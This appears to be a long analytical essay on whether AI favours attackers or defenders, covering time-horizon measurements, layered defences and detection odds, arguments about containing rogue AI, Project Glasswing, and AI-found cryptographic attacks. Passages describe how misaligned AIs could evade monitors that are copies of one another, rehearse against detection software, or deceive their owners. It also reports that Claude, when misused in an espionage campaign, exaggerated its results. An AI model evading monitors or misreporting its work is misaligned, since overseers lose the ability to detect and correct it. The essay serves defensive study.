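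### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, has produced the best-known measure of how well models handle longer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon uses human time as a measure of difficulty, so a model with a 12-hour horizon does not necessarily work for 12 hours or plan 12 hours ahead.

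Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. From 2019 through 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and the recent pace may be nearer four. Two years of work by one person is about 4,000 hours, a little over eight doublings from 12 hours. Models would reach it around the end of 2030 at the slower pace and late in 2028 at the faster one.

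Two analyses bear on how far to trust this extrapolation. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long tasks take people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is little more than one doubling, so it would move the date by only five to eight months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody yet knows how hard the step from days to years will be.

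The largest discrepancy comes from work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the chart-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, real work would lag behind the chart by about five doublings, or 20 to 35 months. But Naam also found that the gap was growing, so AI's progress on real work may be following a slower trend.

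Even an accurate time horizon would not measure performance against an opponent. A software task can take a person months without anyone trying to undo the work, and a 50% success rate is too low for a defence that has to succeed the first time.

### Tasks with no quick check

Strategy is also difficult to score. In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), models kept improving rapidly at work that a computer can check, but did worse on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

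In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. A long defence is among the most open-ended kinds of work, because nobody can check in advance that the plan is right, and if no attack comes, the defenders may never learn whether they prevented one.

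Barak and Edelman had given a reason to expect such a gap. In reinforcement learning, a system learns little if it must complete many steps before getting any reward and usually fails along the way. With a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, 37% of attempts survive 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 survives 1,000. AlphaZero could also return to any position and try a different move, whereas a company cannot go back and try a different decision. Reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games when they wrote, but it has since driven much of the progress in mathematics and coding, where a computer can supply the reward quickly.

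Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that being worse at a task doesn't mean improving at it slowly. Todd estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. One test compares the scores that models give conceptual arguments with those given by human experts. If the trend since 2023 continues, AI would match the experts in the first half of 2028. On a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Todd argues that the usual training methods still work on hard-to-check tasks, only more slowly, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others.

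Both accounts could be true, since a gap can widen while performance on both sides improves. But none of Todd's examples involves an opponent who learns, and their results arrive much sooner than those of a two-year defence. Two years may therefore be too short an estimate for strategy.

On present evidence, people are still better strategists than AI, and experiments on human-AI teams suggest that people should keep that role and use AI for the rest. AI's weakness at strategy also limits AI attackers, which would have to plan for years with little feedback. If AI becomes good at strategy, rogue AI will be a far more dangerous opponent, and adding a person to the defending side may by then make its decisions worse. The human half of the substitution premise is therefore probably false today, but it is most likely to become true when rogue AI is most dangerous to defenders.

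## Do narrow tools leave gaps that attackers can use?

If people make the strategic decisions, bounded services of the kind Drexler describes could do the rest. One would find software flaws, another would install repairs, and others would watch for intruders. Each might do its job better than any person, but attackers could still succeed if they found a defensive task that none of the services does.

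### How a defence made of tools can fail

An attacker may come through an area that no tool covers. Before the Second World War, France built the Maginot Line, a string of fortifications along part of its eastern border, but did not extend it along the Belgian border, and the Germans took advantage of this in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give cost as a significant reason for the omission, so a gap can stay open even when everyone knows about it.

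Two tools can also both work as designed and still leave a gap at the handover between them. Suppose one tool finds a flaw in a hospital's infusion pumps and writes a correct fix, and another installs fixes on every machine in the hospital's register. The pumps are not in the register because they belong to an outside supplier, so they stay vulnerable even though both tools have finished their tasks.

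Another gap is the delay between detection and response. An intruder might start copying patient records at two in the morning and trigger a monitoring service's alarm one minute later. If nobody can disconnect the server until an administrator arrives at eight, the intruder has nearly six more hours to copy records.

Finally, some attacks are unforeseen. Before 11 September 2001, American airlines trained crews to cooperate with hijackers because they assumed hijackers wanted to land and bargain. The training was no use against people who meant to crash the aircraft. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak counts the 11 September attacks among the large attacks in which more intelligence would have helped the defenders most. He adds that many such attacks might not have happened if the attackers had predicted the results better, since the results often did not serve their aims.

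Faster tools reduce delays, and a shared register would fix the handover at the hospital. An uncovered area needs someone with the money or authority to cover it. An unforeseen attack is harder to prevent, because someone has to think of it before the attacker does. The site missing from the guard's list is an example of this problem.

### One way in is enough

Suppose a system has 100 independent entry points, and the defenders' tools close each one with probability 0.99. The chance that they close all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so an attacker who tries every entry point has about a 63% chance of getting in. For a 99% chance of closing them all, the tools' failure rate at each entry point would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,000.

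Existential Risks Observatory uses the name "single domain theorem" for the general claim that if attackers can win in one domain, and that domain is enough for them to take over, success in all the others does not save the defenders. This is true almost by definition, but it leaves open how many domains are enough for a takeover on their own.

The 37% figure also depends on the entry points failing independently. If one program guards all 100 and they can only fail together, there is a 99% chance that all of them are closed and a 1% chance that all of them are open.

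Defenders can do better by putting several defences behind each entry point. Two independent layers that each stop 99% of attacks let through only one in 10,000, which is the standard the 100 entry points required. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, works out how far this can go. Let *p* be the chance that a layer fails, *n* the number of layers and *N* the number of independent attempts. The chance that at least one attempt gets through every layer is:

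*L* = 1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)^*N*

With ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, five attempts have about a one in 1,000 chance of producing a breach. If attackers make five million attempts, 17 more such layers are enough to keep the risk that low. Lohn notes that today's worms and botnets repeat the same technique, so against any one target their attempts usually all fail or all succeed. AI might make every attempt different. His result suggests that defenders could cope with this by adding layers, although each one costs money and may slow down legitimate users.

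Attackers who learn are much more dangerous. If every attempt starts afresh, breaking through those ten weak layers takes about 4,600 attempts on average. But an attacker who can defeat one layer at a time, and remember how to get past it, fails only about 13 times before getting through all ten, according to Lohn's formula for this case, *n*(1 − *p*)/*p*. The attacker's work then grows in proportion to the number of layers instead of exponentially.

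### Making attackers avoid notice

Barak's answer is to watch for attackers as well as try to keep them out. Someone who wants help with a weapon has to get past an AI's refusals only once if they are the only safeguard, but has to escape notice in every query if the company also looks for suspicious users. Barak was writing mainly about people who misuse AI, but he said in a later comment that the same applies to misaligned AIs.

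An attacker, too, may need many things to go right. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, all of which must go unnoticed, and defenders notice each one independently with probability 0.1. The chance that they notice none is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they notice each step with probability 0.2, it falls to about 1%.

Detection also restores much of what defenders lose when attackers learn. Lohn considers 100,000 attackers facing 15 layers, each of which takes an average of 20 attempts to break. If defenders detect 5% of attempts, the chance that any attacker gets through unnoticed is less than 5%. Doubling the detection rate to 10% reduces that chance to about one in 100 million. The calculation assumes that defenders repair everything a detected attacker has broken, and that attackers do not share what they learn. Lohn thinks human attackers would be reluctant to share widely in case defenders were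 listening, but copies of one AI might have less reason to be.

All these figures assume that the chances of detection are independent, and often they won't be. Suppose half of attackers use a method that the monitoring software cannot detect, while the other half face a 0.2 chance of detection at each step. The average is still 0.1 per step, but the share of attackers who complete all 20 steps unnoticed rises from 12% to about 51%. If attackers can rehearse against a copy of the software, as KataGo's opponents did, they will all choose the undetectable method.

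Using many AI monitors does not help if they are copies of one another. One commenter on *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* observed that a population of AIs would be far more uniform than a human one, because the most powerful AI could copy itself onto most of the available computers. If developers failed to align it, every copy would be misaligned for the same reason, and a monitor might share the fault it was supposed to find. Drexler would use varied systems that compete with and check one another. That helps if they really differ, but two models trained on much the same text may overlook the same attack.

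Once defenders notice an intruder, they also have to remove it before it does harm. In another of Lohn's models, defenders do not expect any layer to hold, and use each one to gain time. If discovering an intruder takes as long on average as breaking one layer, the intruder's chance of getting through 20 layers undiscovered is e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. If attackers become twice as fast and defenders do not, the chance rises to e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. Defenders can slow attackers down, for example by limiting how fast anyone can transfer files or by requiring human approval for risky actions.

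### What happens as both sides invest

Better AI will improve the tools of both attackers and defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that when both sides invest more, which side gains can change as investment grows.

Their model of software attacks starts with *N* flaws in the defender's systems. The attacker puts in enough effort to find *A* of them, and the defender enough to find *D*. Each searches at random. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. As long as neither side has found everything, the expected number is:

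usable flaws = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

The table applies this to a system with 100 flaws. The last column shows what happens if the attacker improves while the defender never finds more than ten.

| Flaws the attacker finds | Usable flaws if the defender finds as many | Usable flaws if the defender finds only ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 45 |
| 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 100 | 0 | 90 |

When both sides search little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more flaws to use. Beyond the halfway point, the defender has already repaired most of what the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling*.

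They find the same pattern in ground invasions. Suppose there are ten places to cross a border, each with room for one division, and an attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through. If each side has two divisions, the defender puts a fifth of a division at each place. The attacker sends a full division to each of two places, and in the model 1.2 divisions break through. If each side has five divisions, the defender can put half a division at each place. The attacker can fit only twice that at any crossing, so nothing gets through. Here the defence holds well before it reaches maximum strength, because defending a position is easier than taking it.

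More investment will eventually favour the defender if full coverage of a point stops attacks there and the defender can afford to cover every point. Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose defenders fire two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting. Then 9% of the missiles get through, an average of 0.9 in an attack of ten and nine in an attack of 100. Defenders cannot solve this by filling the sky with interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

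Biology may be another exception. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model.

The model is encouraging for software, but it assumes a fixed number of flaws and a single round of searching, whereas programmers keep adding flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would have a decisive advantage if their tools could find a large majority of the flaws faster than new ones appeared. Defenders would also gain if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws, because they would already have repaired the flaws that attackers found. So similarity between AI systems could help here, although it also makes monitors fail together.

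Searching code for flaws is repetitive work with a clear result, so bounded services could do nearly all of it, but someone still has to use them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which covers organisations with lagging security, points out that the hopeful result depends on companies investing in defence. For companies that don't, shown in the last column of the table, better AI only makes things worse.

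### Prepared and unprepared worlds

Yudkowsky doubts that any safe tool could be enough to protect the world. In 2022 he argued that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning something an AI too weak to be dangerous could do to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. He reasoned that such an act would have to be beyond human ability, and that an AI capable of it could not be safe merely by being weak. He notes that people have looked for a counterexample without finding one.

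The argument has a gap, because a tool can be beyond human ability without being dangerous. A chess engine finds moves that no person could find, and it is harmless. A tool that finds software flaws could surpass every human expert and still only return a list, though its users would have to keep that list from attackers. But Yudkowsky has a good reply. Even perfectly secure software would not stop a careless company from training a rogue AI, so a collection of safe tools would also need a way to find and stop that company.

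His claim also assumes that the world has done little to prepare by the time one developer, or a handful, has built AGI and must act before others catch up.

Drexler imagines a world that prepared much earlier. AI services would play attackers and defenders in a long design competition, using simulations that deliberately favoured the attackers. Governments or other institutions would then install the winning defences, with far more resources than were needed in the simulations. They would monitor what potentially dangerous actors could physically do, and act if any came near a threatening capability. Drexler argues that an unaligned superintelligence would not necessarily be able to take over such a world. He points out that Bostrom defined an AI's "superpowers" as abilities far beyond those of the rest of civilisation combined, so an AI could be brilliant at hacking or strategy and still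 have no superpowers if its opponents had comparable systems.

Drexler's account assumes that highly capable services arrive before any dangerous agent of similar ability, that nobody opposes the preparations, and that powerful governments would see enough common interest to accept the surveillance. He calls the account an abstract sketch and leaves open how the world would get there. Barak's doubt that there will be an interval between inventing an AI scientist and deploying powerful agents applies here too. Many companies already use AI agents, so any preparation has to happen while those agents are in use.

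Drexler and Yudkowsky could both be right. A company with only six months may have no weak pivotal act available, but a world that had spent ten years installing thousands of modest AI services might be secure. Most of the disagreement is about whether the world will have ten years and will use them to install those services.

Barak's position requires less foresight. He argues that the harm a misaligned AI can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs and might rule the world if it were moved 200 years into the past, but today it is poor and isolated because other countries are so much stronger. Barak suggests treating intelligence, roughly, as a quantity that computing power can increase. Defenders can then contain misaligned AIs as long as they control much more intelligence, and they would tend to discover dangerous technologies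 first, with time to prepare. He also expects the difficulty of an attack to rise steeply with the scale of the harm, so that killing nearly everyone would be far harder than killing many.

In this account, whoever controls most of the world's computing power keeps preparing indefinitely. Barak hopes they will be at least somewhat responsive to the public. His argument also requires most powerful AIs to be aligned at any given time. One commenter doubted this, because companies that spend effort aligning their AIs may fall behind those that don't. Barak replied that customers will pay for alignment because it makes AI more useful. Another reader pointed out that a deceptive AI could be very useful until it turned on its owners. If many of the defenders' AIs were copies with the same hidden fault, the defenders could lose their advantage in computing power in a day.

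One reader objected that defenders need a timely answer to every dangerous technology. If ten such technologies appeared within a few years, and the world had a 95% chance of being ready for each, it would have only a 60% chance of being ready for all ten. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave the example of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, which immune systems might not recognise and which he thought about 50 experts could in principle build. Barak answered that defence is not infinitely harder than attack, and that 5,000 experts preparing a defence would have a good chance against 50 attackers. Greenblatt replied that 5,000 might not be enough, because the attackers' advantage could be well over 100 to one. Someone else expected mirror bacteria to be too hard to make and ultimately possible to counter. The first reader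 agreed that the ratio is probably finite for most technologies, but noted that stopping an asteroid heading for Earth in 1825 would also have required only a finite defence, which nobody at the time could have provided. Relative power therefore helps only if defenders have a large enough advantage in each field that matters, early enough to use it.

### Who looks for the gaps?

Defenders can usually close a known gap by adding another tool, but a service that reads code will not report that nobody is responsible for the hospital's pumps. To find that gap, someone has to look at all the services together, work out how an attacker might combine weaknesses in several of them, and decide what to build before the attack comes. Dividing the work into narrow services was supposed to make this kind of overall planning unnecessary. If the attacker is better at it than the defenders, the attacker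 will tend to find the gaps first. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* proposes that a defensive AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the misaligned AIs it faces, much as security services need people who can use guns as well as terrorists can. The paper presents this as roughly right, not exact.

Drexler thinks coordination can itself be a fairly narrow job. For example, the managers of a chemical plant do not need to know everything its chemists, engineers and accountants know. He also describes a translation system in which one component sent pieces of each sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks, which had developed specialities during training. But both examples involve assigning recognised work to specialists, and a gap is work that nobody has recognised yet.

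His design competition is a better answer because it turns the search for gaps into a service. Defenders could give an AI a detailed model of their whole system and a month of computing time, and ask for the easiest ways to break in. It would return a list and stop. People could then decide which gaps to close and use other services to close them. The AI playing the attacker would have to plan about as well as a real attacker, so the symmetry thesis would still apply to its abilities. But it would need no authority to act and no continuing task. Whether an AI with those abilities would be dangerous anyway is a question about the danger premise. The search would also be only as good as the model, so it would miss gaps involving the pumps if the model left them out.

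An institution could keep that model up to date and act on the results. Civil aviation shows that institutions can find and close gaps across an entire field without a single mind directing the work. Investigators study each crash, and regulators then change the rules for every airline. Barak puts the rate at about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. He also notes that the death rate per kilometre travelled took 50 years to fall by a factor of about 100, halving roughly every seven and a half years. But aviation could survive its crashes while it learned from them, and it was mostly learning about weather, machines and human error, not about opponents who were studying the regulators.

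An institution facing an opponent has to close gaps quickly compared with the rate at which new ones appear. The average number open at any time equals the number that appear each month multiplied by the months it takes to close one. If two appear each month and each takes three months to close, about six are open on average. To reduce that to 0.1, the institution would have to close each gap within about a day and a half. That is realistic for a software repair, but not for a gap that requires a new law or an agreement between countries.

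Political will may be scarcer than ability. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disputes many of Yudkowsky's conclusions. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he agrees that the world might well respond in a completely unproductive way even if everyone accepted the danger. The institution would also have to obey the law, while a rogue AI could steal money and computers. But Existential Risks Observatory points out that lawful defenders can expect public funds and help from the authorities.

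An institution with good services could survey for gaps and plan how to close them itself if gaps appear slowly and no single failure is fatal. The claim that bounded services are not enough is most plausible when one missed gap could be fatal and attackers can find new ones within hours. The institution would then face heavy pressure to let one AI search for gaps, decide which to close and act without waiting for approval.

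## How AI is used to defend software and encryption

Software defenders already feel some of this pressure. AI now finds flaws faster than people can repair them, and attackers have similar AI.

### A contest that kept people out

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, to test whether AI could do a whole software repair by itself. The finalists built *cyber reasoning systems*, programs that find and fix flaws in other programs. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second, the rules prohibited human interaction. Systems scored points for finding a flaw, proving it was real and repairing it correctly, and speed and accuracy also counted.

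The organisers had planted flaws in real open-source software. MeriTalk reports that the systems found 54 of them in 54 million lines of code and repaired 43, or about 80% of those they found. CyberScoop gave the results first announced as 77% found and 61% repaired, while DARPA later gave 86% and 68%. Both pairs of percentages fit the same counts if the total was 70 planted flaws at first and 63 after a correction. In the semi-final a year earlier, the systems had found 37% and repaired 25%. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a repair took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152.

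The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They repaired 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs.

*SoK* (2026), a systematic analysis of the contest, calls it the largest so far for fully autonomous systems of this kind. The three winners all combined language models with *fuzzing*, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash. Team Atlanta, in first place, ran several independent flaw-finders side by side, so one could find flaws that another missed. Trail of Bits used language models mainly to suggest inputs for the fuzzer and to write repairs. Theori, in third place, relied more on language models to read the code and work out where a flaw might be. After writing a repair, a system could run the program again to check that the crash was gone and everything else still worked.

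This is close to Drexler's collection of bounded services. One component finds a flaw, another proves it exists, another repairs it, and the job ends. But the contest had no attacker studying the repairs to find a way around them, and nobody had to persuade a hospital to install one. The contest is good evidence that AI can produce protective repairs without human help, but it provides little evidence about whether those repairs would hold against an opponent.

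### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began a much larger effort in April 2026, after training a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too good at attacking software to release to the public. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists eleven outside partners that received the model for defensive work, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the programme later grew to about 200 organisations.

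The model found nearly all of its first flaws without human steering. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. By the end of July, the project had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

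Repairs have been much slower, especially in open-source software, where volunteers do much of the maintenance. Claude produces a list of candidate flaws. An outside security firm then reproduces each one, judges how serious it is and writes a report. The maintainers design and release a repair, which users then have to install. Anthropic publishes counts for most of these stages. The May figures below come from its update that month, *Project Glasswing* (2026), and from a mailing-list post at Openwall (2026). The November figures come from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026).

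| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 | 3 |

At that average rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the 4,458 reported but unfixed flaws. The true figure is probably lower, because some reports are wrong or duplicates, maintainers have had little time to act on recent ones, and Anthropic misses some unannounced fixes.

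Anthropic calls human review the slowest step. By November, the security firms had checked 6,376 candidates, about 17% of the total, and confirmed 94% of those as real. To save time, Anthropic has sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check. This mostly shifts the backlog to the maintainers, some of whom had already asked Anthropic by May to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design repairs.

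Companies have repaired their own code faster than open-source projects have. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs, customers used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic says much of the difference arises because open-source repairs depend on volunteers and disclosure procedures.

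A serious open-source flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks to repair on average, compared with 45 minutes in DARPA's contest. The flaws were different, so the times are not directly comparable, but writing code is very unlikely to take up most of the two weeks. Most of the delay, *D* in the earlier response-time formula, comes from people agreeing that a flaw matters, testing the repair and deciding to release it. A more strategic AI would not remove that delay unless people also gave it authority over their software.

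This is evidence for the deployment premise, since finding a flaw protects nobody until it is fixed. It is weaker evidence for the substitution premise, because the bottleneck is a shortage of people, which more reviewers and paid maintainers could relieve without a goal-directed AI. Anthropic has said it will shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing and fixing them.

### Disputes about the numbers

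Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has been checking Anthropic's figures against its public records. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's itemised ledger, compared with 629 on its dashboard. Between early September and November, the dashboard total rose by 208 and the ledger total by 15. Even the dashboard's 629 fixes are only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic has reported to maintainers.

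The security expert Bruce Schneier complained much earlier about the low number of repairs. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also objected that Anthropic withheld the details outsiders would need to check its results. Describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, however. As a compromise, Anthropic publishes a *hash* of each finding, a short code computed from the details that does not reveal them. When Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the details have not changed.

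Delay also creates extra work. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. By November, the ledger listed more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, up from two in September.

He also compared how severely people and AI rated the same flaws. Of the flaws in the ledger that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Deciding what to repair first is one of the main strategic choices in a long defence, and a list that marks nine in ten flaws as urgent is little help, so people still had something to add on this task.

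Attackers have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. Garrity thinks this shows that the danger is overstated. But attackers never use most flaws, whoever finds them, and the number could be low partly because defenders fixed the most useful ones in time. It also leaves out the thousands of flaws that Anthropic has not disclosed, which attackers with good AI may find. The figure suggests that Glasswing has so far been mainly a race to clear a backlog, with little sign yet that attackers are changing their methods in response.

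### How good the AI is at attacking

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates finding a flaw from developing an *exploit*, a way to use the flaw to make a program misbehave. Epoch combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

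The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Glasswing had also sharply increased spending, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had chosen as examples. When Mythos examined curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thought the model's practical advantage came more from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. Garrity's later comparison of ratings casts some doubt on whether the model is better at judging which flaws matter.

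If small open models can find some of the same flaws as Mythos, restricting Mythos gives defenders only a temporary advantage. Epoch expected that wide access to these abilities would force defenders to fix flaws much faster.

Only one of Epoch's tests focused explicitly on defence. A high score for attacking a fixed target also doesn't show how an AI would fare against defenders who notice and respond. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But Quinn, writing about the evaluation for the news site Digit, noted that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Claude Mythos Preview later became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks from start to finish, one of them in three of ten attempts.

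### An attack carried out mostly by AI

Real attackers had used AI on a large scale before Mythos existed. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about an operation it had detected that September. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them.

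Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The human attackers chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign, such as approving the move from gathering information to breaking in and deciding what data to take. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second. It sometimes exaggerated its results, claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret, so the attackers had to check them.

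The attackers divided the work much as Barak and Edelman recommend for defenders, with AI handling the fast tactical steps and people keeping control of the strategy. This suggests that an attack can be dangerous without a long-horizon AI. The share of work done by AI can still be misleading. If it is a share of working time, and the human part took as long as before, even infinitely fast AI could make a campaign only five to ten times faster. To speed it up further, the attackers would have to let AI make strategic decisions too.

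The defence was slower, as Anthropic spent about ten days investigating the extent of the operation while banning accounts and notifying the affected organisations. Banning an account does not stop a determined group from opening another or switching to an unmonitored model. The operation is therefore a better example of an adaptive opponent than anything in Glasswing, although the source describes only one operation and not how the group responded to losing access.

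AI has also helped to stop an attack in progress. At a bank in the Glasswing programme, Mythos helped staff detect and prevent a $1.5 million transfer after an attacker had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to support the request. The bank needed a good answer about one suspicious payment that day, rather than a plan lasting two years.

### Breaking and replacing encryption

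Encryption, by contrast, can rely on a fixed strategy. Designers can publish every detail of a good scheme, and users can keep it unchanged for decades, as long as they keep their keys secret and the underlying mathematical problem is as hard as the designers believe.

AI has begun to test that condition. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for *digital signatures*, which let a computer confirm who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers, which could break much of today's cryptography if engineers can build them large enough. In July 2026, after HAWK had survived two years of expert review, Anthropic published an attack that effectively halved its key strength. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000.

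Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength in bits, and breaking one with *n* bits takes about 2ⁿ steps. Halving 128 bits to 64 would cut the number of steps by a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

They could act that quickly because nobody had deployed it. Replacing encryption that people already use takes years. NIST, the US standards agency, asked for quantum-resistant schemes in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. They include ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, a signature scheme. NIST's draft plan from that year would have allowed some older methods until 2035. Two computers can use a new scheme only when both support it, so programmers have to change the software on browsers, servers, bank machines and many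 devices that their makers rarely update.

Opponents can exploit the delay without doing anything clever. They can record encrypted messages today and wait for a machine able to read them. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years that information must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until someone can break the old scheme. Some secrets will leak if:

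*x* + *y* > *z*

If medical records must stay private for 20 years and replacing their encryption takes ten, a codebreaking machine that arrives in 25 years will be able to read some records that must still be private. Nothing done later can protect messages that an opponent has already copied, so the best defence is to start replacing the encryption early.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on *lattice* cryptography, the family that includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA. An internal Claude model found the results, and a computer checked the proofs. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the schemes' security depends on the difficulty of problems such as finding an unusually short step between two points. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice schemes, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*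 (The Record, 2026). The fourth presents a new attack, a quantum algorithm that solves in quasi-polynomial time certain problems on lattices with extra structure.

An example of quasi-polynomial growth is *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*. When *n* is 1,024, this equals 2¹⁰⁰, which is enormous but far smaller than the exponential 2ⁿ, which equals 2¹⁰²⁴. An attack whose running time grows quasi-polynomially can threaten a scheme as computers improve, even if it is impractical at today's key sizes.

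A computer could confirm that the proofs were valid, but people had to work out what they meant for the encryption in use. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026), a panel of cryptographers concluded that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. On 3 December, NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in those standards.

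That week US officials also urged a faster switch to quantum-resistant encryption, for a separate reason. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use prompted the warning, though the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

Encryption fits the deployment premise well, because a standard protects people only once they install it, and opponents want to read their messages. It fits the adaptation premise badly, because the institutions involved can settle most of the plan years in advance and need deadlines, money and persistence to carry it out. They can even prepare for surprises by encrypting messages with both an old scheme and a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. But AI may change how often surprises arrive. If it broke an important standard every year, a ten-year replacement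 programme could not keep up, and an AI strategist would not speed up updates to the world's bank machines.

### The cost of repairing in a hurry

Faster repair is an obvious response to faster attacks, but it has drawbacks. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years.

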